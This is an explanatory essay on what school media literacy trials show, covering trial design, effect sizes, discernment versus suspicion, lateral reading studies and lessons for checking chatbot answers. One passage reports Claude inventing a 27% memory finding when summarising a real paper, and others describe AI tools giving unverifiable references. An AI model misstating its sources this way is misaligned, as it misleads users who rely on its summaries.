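# What school media literacy trials suggest about teaching students to judge AI systems

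## What the trials test and how good judgment is scored

Media literacy is the ability to find, judge and use information from news, websites, social media and other media. School programmes range from a single video followed by a quiz to a course with homework that runs for months. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) notes that such programmes have multiplied since 2016. New Jersey became the first US state to require them from kindergarten onward.

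AI literacy, the newer subject, means knowing how AI systems work and fail, and being able to use and judge them accordingly. Many students meet these systems as chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which answer in text using a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The OECD, the intergovernmental body that runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, plans to assess media and AI literacy together in 2029. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of the plan, argues that each subject needs the other, because students will miss much of what shapes their news if they don't know how AI selects and produces content, and will miss the values and biases in its output if they learn only the technology. The draft cites error-filled answers as one reason for the new lessons and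 includes the technology industry's economic and political interests among the things students should understand.

The OECD and the European Commission also launched an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools in June 2026. *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (Rowe, 2026) describes the framework's four domains (engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it) and its expectation that students learn when not to use AI. Some educators think the older lessons are outdated. In *Why Media Literacy Efforts Are Failing to Keep Up With Misinformation* (Klein, 2026), Vikki Katz of Chapman University says that checking a source or looking for a second one is poorly suited to feeds where stories scroll past and disappear.

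A framework sets out what students should learn, but it is not evidence that any lesson teaches it. Media literacy lessons have been tested in trials, some of them large. Trials of AI lessons are few and mostly small, so much of what we can say about teaching students to judge AI is inferred from lessons about news. Even the media literacy trials provide less evidence about schools than their number suggests. *Combatting the Misinformation Crisis* (Droog, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 80 experiments published up to the end of 2022. Researchers ran 65 of them online and only 12 in the field, and in 65 of the 80 they measured results only immediately after the lesson.

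### Trial designs

A quasi-experiment compares students who took a course with students who did not, without assigning them to the two groups at random. A school that signs up for media literacy may have keener teachers or stronger readers than a nearby school, so its students might have scored higher even without the course. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured, such as earlier test scores.

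Random assignment deals with both. In schools, this is usually a cluster-randomized trial, in which whole classes, schools or villages are assigned to conditions by chance. Assigning individual students would expose the comparison group to the lesson, because a teacher can hardly teach only half a class and students talk to each other. The drawback is that students in the same class resemble each other, so each additional classmate adds less information than a student picked at random would. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between classes, 2,500 students in 100 classes of 25 provide about as much information as 735 students picked individually at random.

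Amar and colleagues took two further precautions in their trial in the Indian state of Bihar. They randomly assigned 583 villages to either a media literacy course or placebo classes, which were four sessions of conversational English. A placebo class gives the comparison group the same attention, effort and break from routine, so that only the content differs. Without one, a gain might come from the novelty of having any special course.

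The researchers also used intent-to-treat analysis, which counts all students in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they skipped classes (in Bihar, students attended an average of 2.97 of the four). Dropping the absentees would again skew the comparison towards keener students. The result measures the effect of offering a course, which is usually smaller than the effect on a student who attends all of it.

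### Effects in standard deviations

Trials use different tests, so researchers convert the results to a common scale. They take the difference between the groups' average scores and divide it by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores spread around the average:

effect (d) = (average of taught group − average of untaught group) / SD

If untaught students average 60 points with a standard deviation (SD) of 10, and taught students average 62, the effect is 0.2 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average taught student scores higher than about 58% of untaught students.

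Whether that is a large effect depends on the benchmark. In the 1960s, the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed treating 0.2 SD as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, objects that Cohen based these thresholds on a handful of small laboratory experiments, mostly on undergraduates. Field trials in schools find much smaller effects. Kraft cites an average of 0.06 SD across 141 trials paid for by two large US and British funders. Under Kraft's own cut-offs, as summarised by the Center for Global Development, an effect below 0.05 SD is small and one above 0.20 SD is large. Effects are similar in poorer countries, where Evans and Yuan (2022), in *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?*, found a median effect on learning of 0.10 SD in randomized trials, with similar values in quasi-experiments and larger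 ones in small studies. Many programmes have almost no effect. In Kraft (2023), *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, 36% of the effects from randomized trials with standardized achievement tests fall below 0.05 SD.

Media literacy trials rarely use a broad standardized test. Researchers write their own items, close to what the lesson covered, and Kraft reports that effects on such tests are often two to four times as large as on broad state tests. Amar and colleagues found a gain of 0.32 SD in Bihar in telling true from false information. That is a strong result for a school course, but it does not show three times the benefit of a reading programme that scored 0.10 on a broad test.

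A tiny gain can also look large when nearly all students score alike, because the gain is divided by a small SD. Rossiter, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*, studied reading programmes in low- and middle-income countries and found that one more correct answer on a researcher-made test could equal anything from 0.08 to 0.80 SD. They want researchers to publish the raw result as well. For media literacy, that would mean reporting how many more claims students judged correctly out of ten, which teachers would also want to know.

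### Discernment and general suspicion

Suppose a class judges 100 claims, half of them true. Before any lesson, students accept 60% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones. After lesson A, they accept 40% and 20%. A similar class that takes lesson B instead accepts 70% and 30% afterward.

| | True claims accepted (of 50) | False claims accepted (of 50) | Right out of 100 | Sensitivity | Score on the false claims alone |
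|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 20 | 60 | 0.51 | 60% |
| After lesson A | 20 | 10 | 60 | 0.59 | 80% |
| After lesson B | 35 | 15 | 70 | 1.05 | 70% |

Lesson A has halved belief in falsehoods, but students are still right only 60% of the time because they now also reject ten true claims that they used to accept. The lesson has increased general suspicion, a tendency to reject claims whether they are true or false. Lesson B has improved discernment, which is how much more a person believes true claims than false ones. On a test made only of false claims, students would score 80% after Lesson A and 70% after Lesson B, so a ministry that relied on that test would choose A over the lesson that improved discernment.

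*How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) re-analysed data from seven studies and found real cases in which an intervention lowered belief in false headlines but did not improve discernment, because belief in true headlines fell equally. The paper adds that people see far more true news than false, and this makes lesson A look even worse. If the same students were given 100 claims, 90 of them true, they would judge 60 correctly before the lesson, 44 after lesson A and 70 after lesson B.

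The two mistakes may not be equally harmful. Believing in a fake cancer cure may do more harm than doubting a real one, or less, if the doubt leads a patient to refuse treatment. Guay and colleagues accept that researchers may weight the errors differently, as long as they say so before running the experiment.

Droog and colleagues counted 51 results on how people judged false items, but only 19 on how they judged true ones. Of the 51 results on false items, 40 were improvements. On true items, people got worse at recognising accurate information in 10 results and better in two. Of the 11 results that measured discernment directly, nine were positive. The usual lesson therefore seems to improve people's judgment, often while also adding some suspicion, but for a large part of the literature nobody can tell how large each effect is.

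Simple percentages have another weakness. They mix how well students tell true from false with how high they set the bar for believing anything. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in research on memory, separates the two. It assumes that every claim gives the student some impression of truthfulness, that true claims give a stronger impression on average, and that the student accepts whatever clears the bar. If the impressions from true and from false claims each form a bell curve of the same width, the distance between the two peaks is the student's sensitivity:

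sensitivity = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in SDs from the middle. It is 0.253 for 60% and −0.253 for 40%, and the difference between them is the 0.51 in the table. The small rise to 0.59 after lesson A is real, because keeping a 20-point gap takes slightly more sensitivity when students accept few claims than when they accept about half. But their bar has moved 0.55 SD towards disbelief, which cancels the benefit. With the bar back midway between the peaks, the same students would be right about 62% of the time.

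In *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) explain the bar with an example from marking. Higham moved from Canada, where student essays averaged about 70%, to Britain, where 62% is more typical, and had to lower his marks without changing his mind about any essay. Ratings of headlines from 1 to 7 can shift in the same way. Higham and colleagues modelled raters whose sensitivity stayed fixed at 1 SD. The gap between average ratings of true and false items was 1.00 points when the raters spread their answers over the scale, 1.18 when they became stricter, and 2.18 when they used mostly 1s and 7s. A researcher could easily mistake the last figure for a doubling of skill. Higham and colleagues prefer the area under the curve, which barely changed across the three cases. It amounts to the chance that a randomly picked true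 item gets a higher rating than a randomly picked false one.

Researchers disagree about which score to use. Guay and colleagues recommend the gap between the average ratings of true and false items as the main outcome, and Altay and Pfänder observe in *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* that most researchers have used it. The choice matters most when a lesson changes how students use the rating scale, as a lesson in doubting things might well do. Guay and colleagues also advise looking at true and false items separately, which is a partial safeguard. The better scoring method, signal detection, does not always make interventions look less effective. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues applied it to 33 experiments that warned people about manipulation in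 advance, and found better discrimination without added suspicion. In Italian classrooms, however, Martini, Floris and colleagues found in *The impact of interventions against science disinformation in high school students* that a warning of this type made students rate both valid and invalid posts lower.

### From claims to chatbots

Judgments of 100 chatbot answers can be scored in much the same way as judgments of the 100 claims. Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right.

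Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 homework questions right and a student accepts every answer. The student over-relies on the chatbot 20 times and never under-relies on it. A teacher then warns the class that chatbots make things up, and the student starts rejecting every second answer without checking. Over-reliance falls from 20 cases to 10, but under-reliance rises from zero to 40, and the student's correct verdicts fall from 80 to 50. The warning would still look like a success on a test that contained only wrong chatbot answers, because such a test can't measure under-reliance.

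The parallel with news is limited, though, because a student who doubts a chatbot's answer can work the problem out or look it up. A student who does so may lose only a few minutes by wrongly rejecting the answer. Doubt is therefore much more useful when it leads students to check an answer than when they simply dismiss it. A trial of AI lessons needs to record what students did next as well as whether they clicked "accept".

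Confidence should be scored separately. Calibration is how closely someone's confidence matches how often they, or the system they trust, are right. A student who is 90% sure of each of ten answers and gets six right is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Good calibration does not guarantee discernment. Someone who is 60% sure of every answer and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which ones are wrong. Chatbot users need some ability both to estimate how often the system gets a given type of question right and to pick out the answers worth checking.

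Droog and colleagues found that media literacy lessons raised people's confidence in their judgments in six of the seven experiments that measured it. They treat this as a benefit, but it is one only if accuracy also rises. Students are no more accurate after lesson A than before it, so if they were well calibrated to begin with, any extra confidence would be overconfidence.

Deciding whether to accept single answers is also only one part of judging AI. Students have to judge what these systems can do, how they fail, the incentives of their makers and sellers, and the claims others make about their safety. A test of capabilities and failures can have an answer key. Researchers can ask students which tasks a particular chatbot will get right, then run the chatbot and compare. But the key becomes outdated as new models appear, and a student who has memorised an old model's weaknesses will rely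 too little on its successor.

Judgment about incentives is harder to score. Students can quickly learn that a company earns money from its chatbot, but how far to discount what the company says is a matter of degree, and a student who discounts all of it has repeated lesson A. Claims about safety come from companies, critics, researchers and governments. Some have good evidence behind them and some have very little. Many concern events that have not happened yet, so even experts cannot mark them true or false. A fair test would mix well-supported claims with poorly supported ones, include reassuring and alarming examples of each, and score students on whether they can tell good support from bad.

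### What counts as a failed replication

One trial can mislead through luck, an unusually gifted teacher or a generous test, so it's important to check whether other trials found the same result. Here, a failed replication means that a comparable lesson had no clear effect or that the taught students did worse than the untaught ones. A comparable lesson teaches the same technique to students of similar age, for a similar time, and scores them on a similar outcome. A second trial that finds a smaller gain, but one clearly above zero, replicates the finding and lowers the estimate of the effect.

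A trial that finds no effect is not a failed replication if it was too small to detect one. If a trial of 60 students, half of them taught, finds no difference between the groups, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well) runs from about −0.5 to +0.5 SD. That range includes nearly all the benefits that school programmes normally achieve, as well as harms of the same size. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 SD, researchers need around 350 students if they assign them individually, and about 1,200 if they assign whole classes like the ones described above. For an effect of 0.1 SD, they need roughly 3,100 and 10,700. Few trials of any kind of media literacy lesson are nearly that large.

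Trials also need to measure the same outcomes to be comparable. If one team tests a lesson with only false claims and reports a gain, and another tests with both true and false claims and reports none, both lessons may have had the same effect of making students more suspicious.

The Italian trial was large enough to be informative. Martini and colleagues tested 2,288 students after the first lecture, and on the usual conversion their intervals exclude a gain much above a tenth of a standard deviation. It is harder to judge how well the result applies to other teaching, because each lesson was a single video of about 19 minutes. A null result from such a video is strong evidence against other short videos, but much weaker evidence against a course that lasts for weeks.

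## Checking who is behind a claim: lateral reading

One of the short videos in the Italian trial taught lateral reading, which means leaving an unfamiliar page to see what other sources say about who is behind it. The usual alternative is vertical reading, which means staying on the page and judging it by features such as its design, web address or list of references. The video had no clear effect, but school and university courses that taught lateral reading over several hours have mostly had better results.

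### The procedure and its origin

Vertical reading, or careful reading of a source's own site, would not reveal who backs the International Life Sciences Institute or which companies have left it. *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) reports that the institute's dot-org website describes a nonprofit that improves health through science, but that big food companies support the institute, which has served for years as a vehicle for opposing regulation. An essay in Education Week (2023) adds that the chocolate maker Mars cut ties to avoid "advocacy-led studies" and that Coca-Cola left in 2021.

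A student who lands on that site stops before putting effort into the article, opens a new browser tab and searches for the institute's name. The student then practices click restraint, which means scanning the results for clues about who published each one before opening any of them. A high position in the results proves little, because site owners can tailor their pages to rank well. The student opens one or two promising results, often including a Wikipedia article, and reads just enough to learn the institute's aims, expertise and funding. The student can then read the original page with this in mind or drop it and look for a better source. The curriculum calls dropping a poor source "critical ignoring" and treats it as a skill, because reading bad pages leaves less attention for good ones.

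The routine comes from watching professionals at work. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, observed 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates as they evaluated live websites. One site, minimumwage.com, had an article arguing that higher minimum wages raise prices and cost jobs. The Employment Policies Institute runs the site, and Rick Berman, a public relations executive, is behind the institute. According to Breakstone (2025), in *Digital Literacy in an Age of AI*, fact-checkers took an average of 51 seconds to trace the site to the institute, while historians took 220 and students 318. All the fact-checkers also traced it to Berman, but only 60% of the historians and 40% of the students did.

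These groups were small and differed in much more than one habit. Fact-checkers know a lot about lobby groups and read search results for a living. Their speed suggests what to teach, but it doesn't show whether teenagers improve when taught it.

### What a lesson looks like

The best-known course is Civic Online Reasoning, a free curriculum from the Stanford History Education Group, which Sam Wineburg founded. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2022) includes a full plan for the third of the six Civic Online Reasoning lessons that the team tested in schools.

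The teacher begins by asking what students would look at if they had to judge a website without leaving it. They usually mention the address, the design, the advertisements, or whether the page names an author and a date. The teacher then judges the Against Malaria Foundation's website this way in front of the class. The site does badly because its address ends in .com, its design is plain, its text is in simple bullet points, and it has red tabs for donations. The teacher asks what the class has learned about the organization's expertise and point of view, and the intended answer is that they have learned nothing about either.

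Now the students search in groups. They find that the foundation is a well-respected British charity that distributes bed nets, and that GiveWell, an American organization that rates charities, considers it highly cost-effective.

The second source, a post about malaria by Joseph Mercola, looks much better. Mercola is a physician with more than 280,000 followers, and the post states a specific fact and links to an article. But a search shows that he sells controversial supplements and medical devices, and that the US Food and Drug Administration warned him and his company in 2005, 2006 and 2011 about illegal claims for their products. Students use a worksheet to record what they found, which sources they used and how they know those sources are trustworthy.

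The two examples are well chosen because their surface features mislead in opposite directions. Searching raises students' trust in the charity and lowers their trust in Mercola. If every example were a fraud, the lesson might only teach general suspicion.

### The Lincoln study

Wineburg's group tested a first version of the lessons on 441 students in a West Coast district, without a comparison group. Scores rose, but after reviewing the students' answers and the teachers' comments, the researchers decided to teach fewer strategies more thoroughly and spend more of the time on lateral reading. They tested the revised course in the public high schools of Lincoln, Nebraska, in the spring of 2019. Teachers received training, then taught six lessons of about 50 minutes each over three months as part of the district's required government course. The researchers compared 271 students in these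 classes with 228 who took the usual government course.

According to *A 'Good News' Story* (Sawchuk, 2020), the study took place in six high schools, paired by similar demographics. Researchers randomly assigned half of the schools to the new lessons, so they randomized schools rather than individual students. This explains why descriptions of the design seem to conflict. Andrews calls it a randomized experiment, while the paper's abstract mentions a "matched/control design" and, in the next sentence, a "cluster-randomized" analysis.

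Comparing three schools with three others gives only weak evidence. Suppose the lessons were useless, but in each pair one school's students were going to improve more than the other's anyway. If the researchers randomly chose one school from each pair for the lessons, they would have had a one in eight chance of picking all three faster-improving schools. The number of students also makes the study look more precise than it is. If only a twentieth of the variation in progress were between schools, 499 students in six schools would provide about as much information as 98 students picked individually.

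The gain was large, however. According to Sawchuk, who reported on an early version with about 460 students, the taught group improved by about 2.5 points on a 14-point scale and the comparison group by just over 0.5. The difference of about two points equals one perfect answer, if all seven tasks in the test counted equally. Andrews reports that the taught students doubled their score and still earned only half of the possible points. The two accounts don't quite match, since a score that doubles by rising 2.5 points ends at about 5 out of 14, closer to a third than a half, but in both the students were far from mastering the material.

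It is less clear what the points measure, because students who had merely become more suspicious could have gained some of them. In one task, students with a live internet connection judged a website about climate change that fossil fuel companies sponsor. In others they considered an article by the head of eBay on how technology helps small businesses, an anonymous photo that supposedly showed flowers damaged by the Fukushima disaster, and a reader's comment under a news story. Four of the seven tasks presented a single source that deserved doubt, two asked students to choose between a better source and a worse one, and only one, about a well-maintained Wikipedia article, presented a trustworthy source on its own. Markers did, however, look at students' reasoning as well as their verdicts.

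Wineburg and colleagues list lateral reading as a skill assessed in only one task, the one about the climate website. The total score combines several habits, so we can't use it to work out how many students still failed to leave the page. Breakstone, McGrew and Smith (2024) give a better idea in *Measuring what matters*, which analyses the answers of 109 ninth-graders whose biology teacher taught them five similar hour-long lessons. When asked about a climate website, 7% of the students tried to investigate its source before the lessons and 61% did so afterward. The other 39% still judged the site without leaving it, even though they had been told they could search online.

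Some of the students who did search still wrongly decided that the climate site was credible because engineers worked for the organization, or because large companies such as Exxon Mobil funded it. Finding out who funds a website helps students only if they understand why the funder might want to mislead them.

The Lincoln study had other limits. Sawchuk mentions preliminary evidence that Black students and students who don't speak English at home improved less than their classmates. The researchers were testing their own curriculum, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, paid for the study. Students took the tests at the start and end of the semester, so the results don't show whether they kept the habit over the summer.

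### Repeats and extensions

By late 2025, Breakstone had counted 14 studies of teaching lateral reading, with about 10,000 participants in six countries. The strength of this evidence depends on how the studies were designed, and many of the students were not compared with an untaught group.

The most useful replication in schools comes from Canada, where a different team studied a similar programme called CTRL-F. It teaches students to investigate sources, check claims and trace information back to its original context. In *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues followed 2,278 middle and high school students who completed the programme. Of these, 316 were in classes that the researchers could compare with untaught classes matched by teacher, and 994 students took another test after a delay. They found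 that students used lateral reading more after the lessons. *The Case for a Lateral Reading Approach to Online Source Evaluation*, in Canadian Teacher Magazine, reports that students left the page on 11% of occasions before the seven-hour programme and 59% after it. The share of answers that used meaningful context to support a correct verdict rose from 9% to 50%.

The Canadian figure of 59% is close to the 61% among the American biology students. In both countries, a few hours of lessons seem to get most students to use a once-rare habit when a test prompts them to judge a source, while a large minority carry on as before. The Canadian result counts as a successful replication by the standard set out earlier, although matching classes by teacher is a weaker design than assigning them at random.

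Other studies extended the lessons to new subjects and ages, but compared students only with their own earlier scores. In *Civic Online Reasoning Across the Curriculum*, McGrew and Breakstone (2022) worked with teachers who built the lessons into ninth-grade biology and world geography. The 574 students they tested became significantly better at judging online content, which is encouraging for schools without room for a separate course. In the project that Breakstone, McGrew and Smith describe, for instance, students in a biology unit on caffeine watched a recorded demonstration of lateral reading on an article from a website funded by beverage industry groups. They then practised on another caffeine article, from a crowd-sourced website without editorial review.

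At universities, Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral reading*, found gains in a nutrition course taught entirely online. A much larger project followed at Georgia State University. Digital Inquiry Group's *College students are bombarded by misinformation, so this professor taught them fact-checking* describes six online modules, 150 minutes in total, that instructors added to an introductory course on American government. Across two semesters 3,488 students took the test at the beginning and the end, and their scores improved by 18%. (The Digital Inquiry Group is the successor to Wineburg's Stanford group.)

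It is hard to say how much of that gain came from the modules. *An exploratory analysis of how civic online reasoning develops during college* tracked students at a large public university over three years and found that the same kind of skill improved as they studied. Even in Lincoln, the comparison group gained half a point in one semester. Students may also do better the second time because they know what kind of test to expect. These effects could account for a good part of an 18% improvement, though they could not easily explain a jump from 7% to 61%.

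Younger children can learn some of these skills too. McGill University's *Teaching children to be better, more critical internet users* (2026) reports on a programme for 216 students in grades 4 to 6, in 12 classes at two Quebec schools. The children had short lessons over several days, followed by increasingly difficult practice, and improved in every skill category. Krista Muis, the lead researcher, called the programme "a huge success", but the study compared the students only with their own pretest results. The content also differs from the Lincoln lessons. One task was to identify website features that can indicate trustworthiness, while the malaria lesson aims to stop students relying on such features. The McGill result is therefore evidence that children of this age can learn to search and evaluate, but only weak support for lateral reading itself.

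*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions (2026)* compared training in lateral reading with training in online search in a randomized trial, though with adults rather than school students. The participants were a nationally representative sample of 2,666 people in Germany. Both types of training improved discernment slightly, but some of the improvements were too small to distinguish from zero. Lateral reading mainly reduced trust in untrustworthy sources, while online search training increased trust in trustworthy ones. Two weeks later, discernment had improved in all groups, including the control group, and the groups no longer clearly differed. Teachers may need to teach both skills if they want students to believe good sources as well as doubt bad ones.

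| Study | Participants | Untaught comparison group | Delayed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wineburg and colleagues, Lincoln | 499 high school students | Yes, three of six schools | None reported |
| Brodsky and colleagues, Canada | 2,278 taught middle and high school students | For 316 of them, 287 students in classes matched by teacher | Yes, for 994 students |
| McGrew and Breakstone | 574 ninth-graders | No | None reported |
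| Breakstone, Smith and colleagues | College nutrition students | No | None reported |
| Digital Inquiry Group, Georgia State | 3,488 college students | No | None reported |
| McGill University | 216 children in grades 4 to 6 | No | None reported |
| German trial | 2,666 adults | Yes, assigned at random | Yes, after two weeks |

Scores before and after a course show little about where students go wrong while they search. *Discussing Credibility and Corroboration (2026)* studies how students reason about sources and claims during lateral reading lessons. Such work can help teachers improve a lesson, though it doesn't test whether the lesson works.

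### Checking a chatbot's answer

Nobody appears to have published a trial of whether lateral reading lessons help students judge AI output. We have to infer this from lessons about websites, and the inference is shaky because a chatbot's answer often has no visible author. A student can look up the company that makes the chatbot and its commercial motives, but this is very little help in judging whether a particular answer is right, because the same chatbot can give correct and wrong answers in the same tone.

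Students seem to judge such answers vertically. In a pilot study, the Digital Inquiry Group showed students a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources. An essay in Education Week (2025) quotes one student who praised the answer for touching on "everything you could think of to ask" and another who liked how detailed it was. The essay suggests that the chatbot's confident tone may be to blame. A few remarks from a pilot don't show how common the mistake is, but students make the same mistake with polished websites. Wineburg and Ziv (2024), in *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?*, had already warned that educators might repeat the errors of their outdated internet lessons when they teach about AI. Wineburg and Ziv (2026), in *Think Your Students Know More About AI Than You Do?*, listed four things they believe students don't understand about AI.

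When an answer does cite a source, students can investigate it. Suppose a chatbot tells a student that poetry boosts memory by 27% and cites "Rhyme and reason," a 2019 paper by Sam Illingworth and Kirsten Jack. This example is adapted from *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026), which describes how Illingworth asked Claude to summarize the paper and the summary included this made-up finding.

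The student leaves the chatbot, opens a new tab and searches for the title. The paper does exist, in the academic journal *Climate Risk Management*, but it was published in 2018 rather than 2019, which is a small warning sign. The student then checks who wrote it and finds two researchers with no obvious reason to exaggerate what poetry does for memory. If this had been an unfamiliar website, the check would be nearly complete, and the source would have passed.

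But the claim is false, and the student will discover this only by opening the paper. Illingworth and Jack ran poetry workshops with two community groups in Manchester and Bristol and analysed what the participants' poems showed about their understanding of environmental change. They did not study memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in the paper. The student should reject the claim as stated. Poetry may still affect memory, but a student who wants to know will have to look for research on that question.

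Lateral reading alone would have made things worse here, because the source's good reputation would have made an invented finding seem more credible. On a website, the organization a student investigates is usually responsible for the words on the page. A chatbot puts its own words next to somebody else's name, so students need to check whether the source supports those words as well as whether it is reliable. In *What students should check before trusting an AI answer* (2026), Mary McVee, an education professor at the University at Buffalo, recommends opening the sources a chatbot cites to see whether they back up its answer.

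The step may feel unnatural to students who have learned lateral reading well. Lincoln Public Schools' *Stanford study is latest LPS effort to teach digital citizenship* quotes Dave Nebel, a teacher in the study, who told a class that the method "almost trains you to avoid the actual source you're on". To check a chatbot's citation, students have to go to the source and read until they find the relevant passage. A lesson could teach this with the same contrast as the malaria examples, pairing an answer that its source supports with one that cites an equally respectable source but isn't supported by it.

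Sometimes a reference from an AI tool leads to no real source. Kudelka (2026), in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, asked four widely available AI tools for academic literature in 16 test runs and checked each reference, including whether its DOI (the permanent identifier of a published article) led anywhere. When Kudelka used ordinary language, the tools often returned fewer references than requested, the references repeatedly failed the checks, and few matched those a librarian had found. Structured search terms, joined by words such as AND and OR, produced more references that could be checked, but the results still changed from one run to the next. A student may therefore confirm every reference in an answer and still have an arbitrary selection of the research, because repeating or rewording the question would have produced a different selection.

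Search engines may put an AI-written summary above their results. A student checking a chatbot's answer may read this summary first and take it for an independent second opinion, but it could easily rest on the same web pages or contain a similar mistake. Click restraint should help if students learn to scroll past the summary and look for a result whose publisher they can identify. That, too, is an inference from lessons that researchers tested on ordinary search results.

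AI tools can also do some of the searching. Mike Caulfield, who teaches people to check online information, has developed a routine called "Get It In, Track It Down, Follow Up". In *New AI Information Literacy Videos Released (starring, in part, me)*, Caulfield (2026) recalls testing approaches on more than 1,000 items. He got the best results when he started by giving the tool the whole post or article, including irrelevant parts, without asking a question. Carefully trimmed and worded requests, which many guides recommend, gave worse results. But Caulfield was already an expert at judging what came back, and a student who can't yet tell a good source from a bad one may get much less out of the same routine.

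## Short lists of tips and warning signs

Lateral reading takes a minute or two per source, and few students will do it for every post in a feed. Checking a list of tips is a quicker, simplified form of vertical reading. Students learn a few common signs of false content, such as an odd web address, an emotional headline, spelling errors or a missing date, and look for them in each new item without leaving the page.

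A short list of tips costs almost nothing. A school can put it on a poster, and a platform can show it to millions of people at once. In April 2017, Facebook placed its "Tips to Spot False News" at the top of users' feeds in 14 countries. One of the ten tips was to be skeptical of headlines, because shocking claims that sound unbelievable probably are.

### Why the signs mislead

A warning sign helps only if it appears more often in false stories than in true ones, and even then it can do harm. Suppose 40% of false stories and 10% of true ones have an emotional headline, and a student's feed contains 10 false stories and 90 true ones. The sign appears on four false stories and nine true ones. A student who rejects every story with the sign will be wrong about nine of those 13, and will still miss six false stories. If the student checks the 13 stories instead of rejecting them, they lose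 only a little time.

Honest publishers can show the warning signs for ordinary reasons, as the malaria charity in the Stanford lesson did. Small newspapers have few proofreaders, and real disasters produce shocking headlines. Dishonest publishers can also read the tips and remove most of the signs from a false story by checking the spelling, choosing a better web address and writing a calmer headline. A bad reputation on other people's websites is much harder to remove, which is the main advantage of lateral reading.

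Most people also lean towards doubt before any teaching. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found that people rate true news as much more accurate than false news, but are slightly better at rejecting false stories than at accepting true ones. A list that contains only reasons for doubt therefore addresses the less common mistake, which is believing false stories.

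### Facebook's tips in the United States and India

*A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess and colleagues, 2020) tested the tips on three groups of adults. The American sample of 4,907 people resembled the national population. The two Indian samples were tested with six tips adapted from Facebook and WhatsApp. One was 3,273 Hindi speakers surveyed online, 76% of them college graduates. The other was 3,744 people interviewed in person in a largely rural part of Uttar Pradesh, where 6% were graduates and 11% used WhatsApp. In each sample, a randomly chosen group received the tips, and everyone then rated real headlines on a four-point scale from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate".

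In the table, a headline counts as believed if a participant chose either of the top two ratings. The last two columns are calculated from the percentages using the method explained earlier.

| Sample | False headlines believed, without tips → with tips | Mainstream headlines believed | Sensitivity | Right out of 100, half of them false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, online | 32% → 24% | 57% → 55% | 0.64 → 0.83 | 62.5 → 65.5 |
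| India, online | 49% → 44% | 63% → 60% | 0.36 → 0.40 | 57 → 58 |
| India, rural, face to face | 62%, no clear change | 72%, no clear change | 0.28 | 55 |

Guess and colleagues describe the gains as a 26.5% improvement in discernment in the United States and about 17.5% in the online sample in India. These percentages sound large because the starting gap was small. Americans who did not see the tips rated mainstream headlines only about 0.55 points higher than false ones, and the tips widened that gap by 0.15 points. The tips produced about three more correct verdicts per 100 headlines in the United States and about one more in India.

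Some of the change came from suspicion of news in general. In the United States, ratings of mainstream headlines fell by just under a quarter as much as ratings of false ones. In the online Indian sample, they fell by more than half as much. American ratings fell most for headlines that already seemed implausible to people who weren't given the tips, including true stories from mainstream outlets they didn't recognise. The tips are therefore likely to hurt small, honest news sites most.

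The damage may still be modest in daily life. Guess and colleagues used Americans' browsing records to estimate the effect on people's usual mix of news, most of which comes from famous outlets. They estimated that the share of stories people judged correctly would rise from 62.9% to 64.6%. My invented feed of 100 stories shows a worse result because its student rejects every story with the warning sign, whereas real readers mostly kept trusting the outlets they knew.

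About three weeks later, the Americans' gain in discernment had shrunk to a third. Even that may overstate what they retained, because they had already rated half of the follow-up headlines in the first survey and could have remembered their answers. Indians in the online survey rated new headlines and showed no clear gain, although fewer than half of them took the follow-up. The tips also had no measurable effect on how often Americans visited false news sites or fact-checking sites.

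The tips lowered belief in false headlines clearly more among the online Indians than among the rural ones. But the difference between the two samples in the tips' effect on discernment was small enough to be chance, so these results don't show that tips work for educated people and fail for rural ones.

### Longer training in Bihar and a video in Côte d'Ivoire

*Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Badrinathan, 2021) tested in-person training that included a list of tips. During India's 2019 general election, interviewers visited adults at home in Gaya, a city in Bihar, for up to an hour. They demonstrated a fact-checking website and reverse image search, which finds earlier uses of a picture. They then corrected four false political stories and explained a flyer with six tips. A comparison group learned about plastic pollution instead. Two weeks later, 1,224 people judged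 14 stories, and the training had made no clear difference on average.

Twelve of the 14 stories in the test were false, and participants correctly rejected 9.91 of them on average, which left little room for the training to show a benefit. With only two true stories, the test was also a poor measure of how well participants could tell true stories from false ones. Badrinathan did not measure whether anyone had used the tools in the two weeks between the training and the test.

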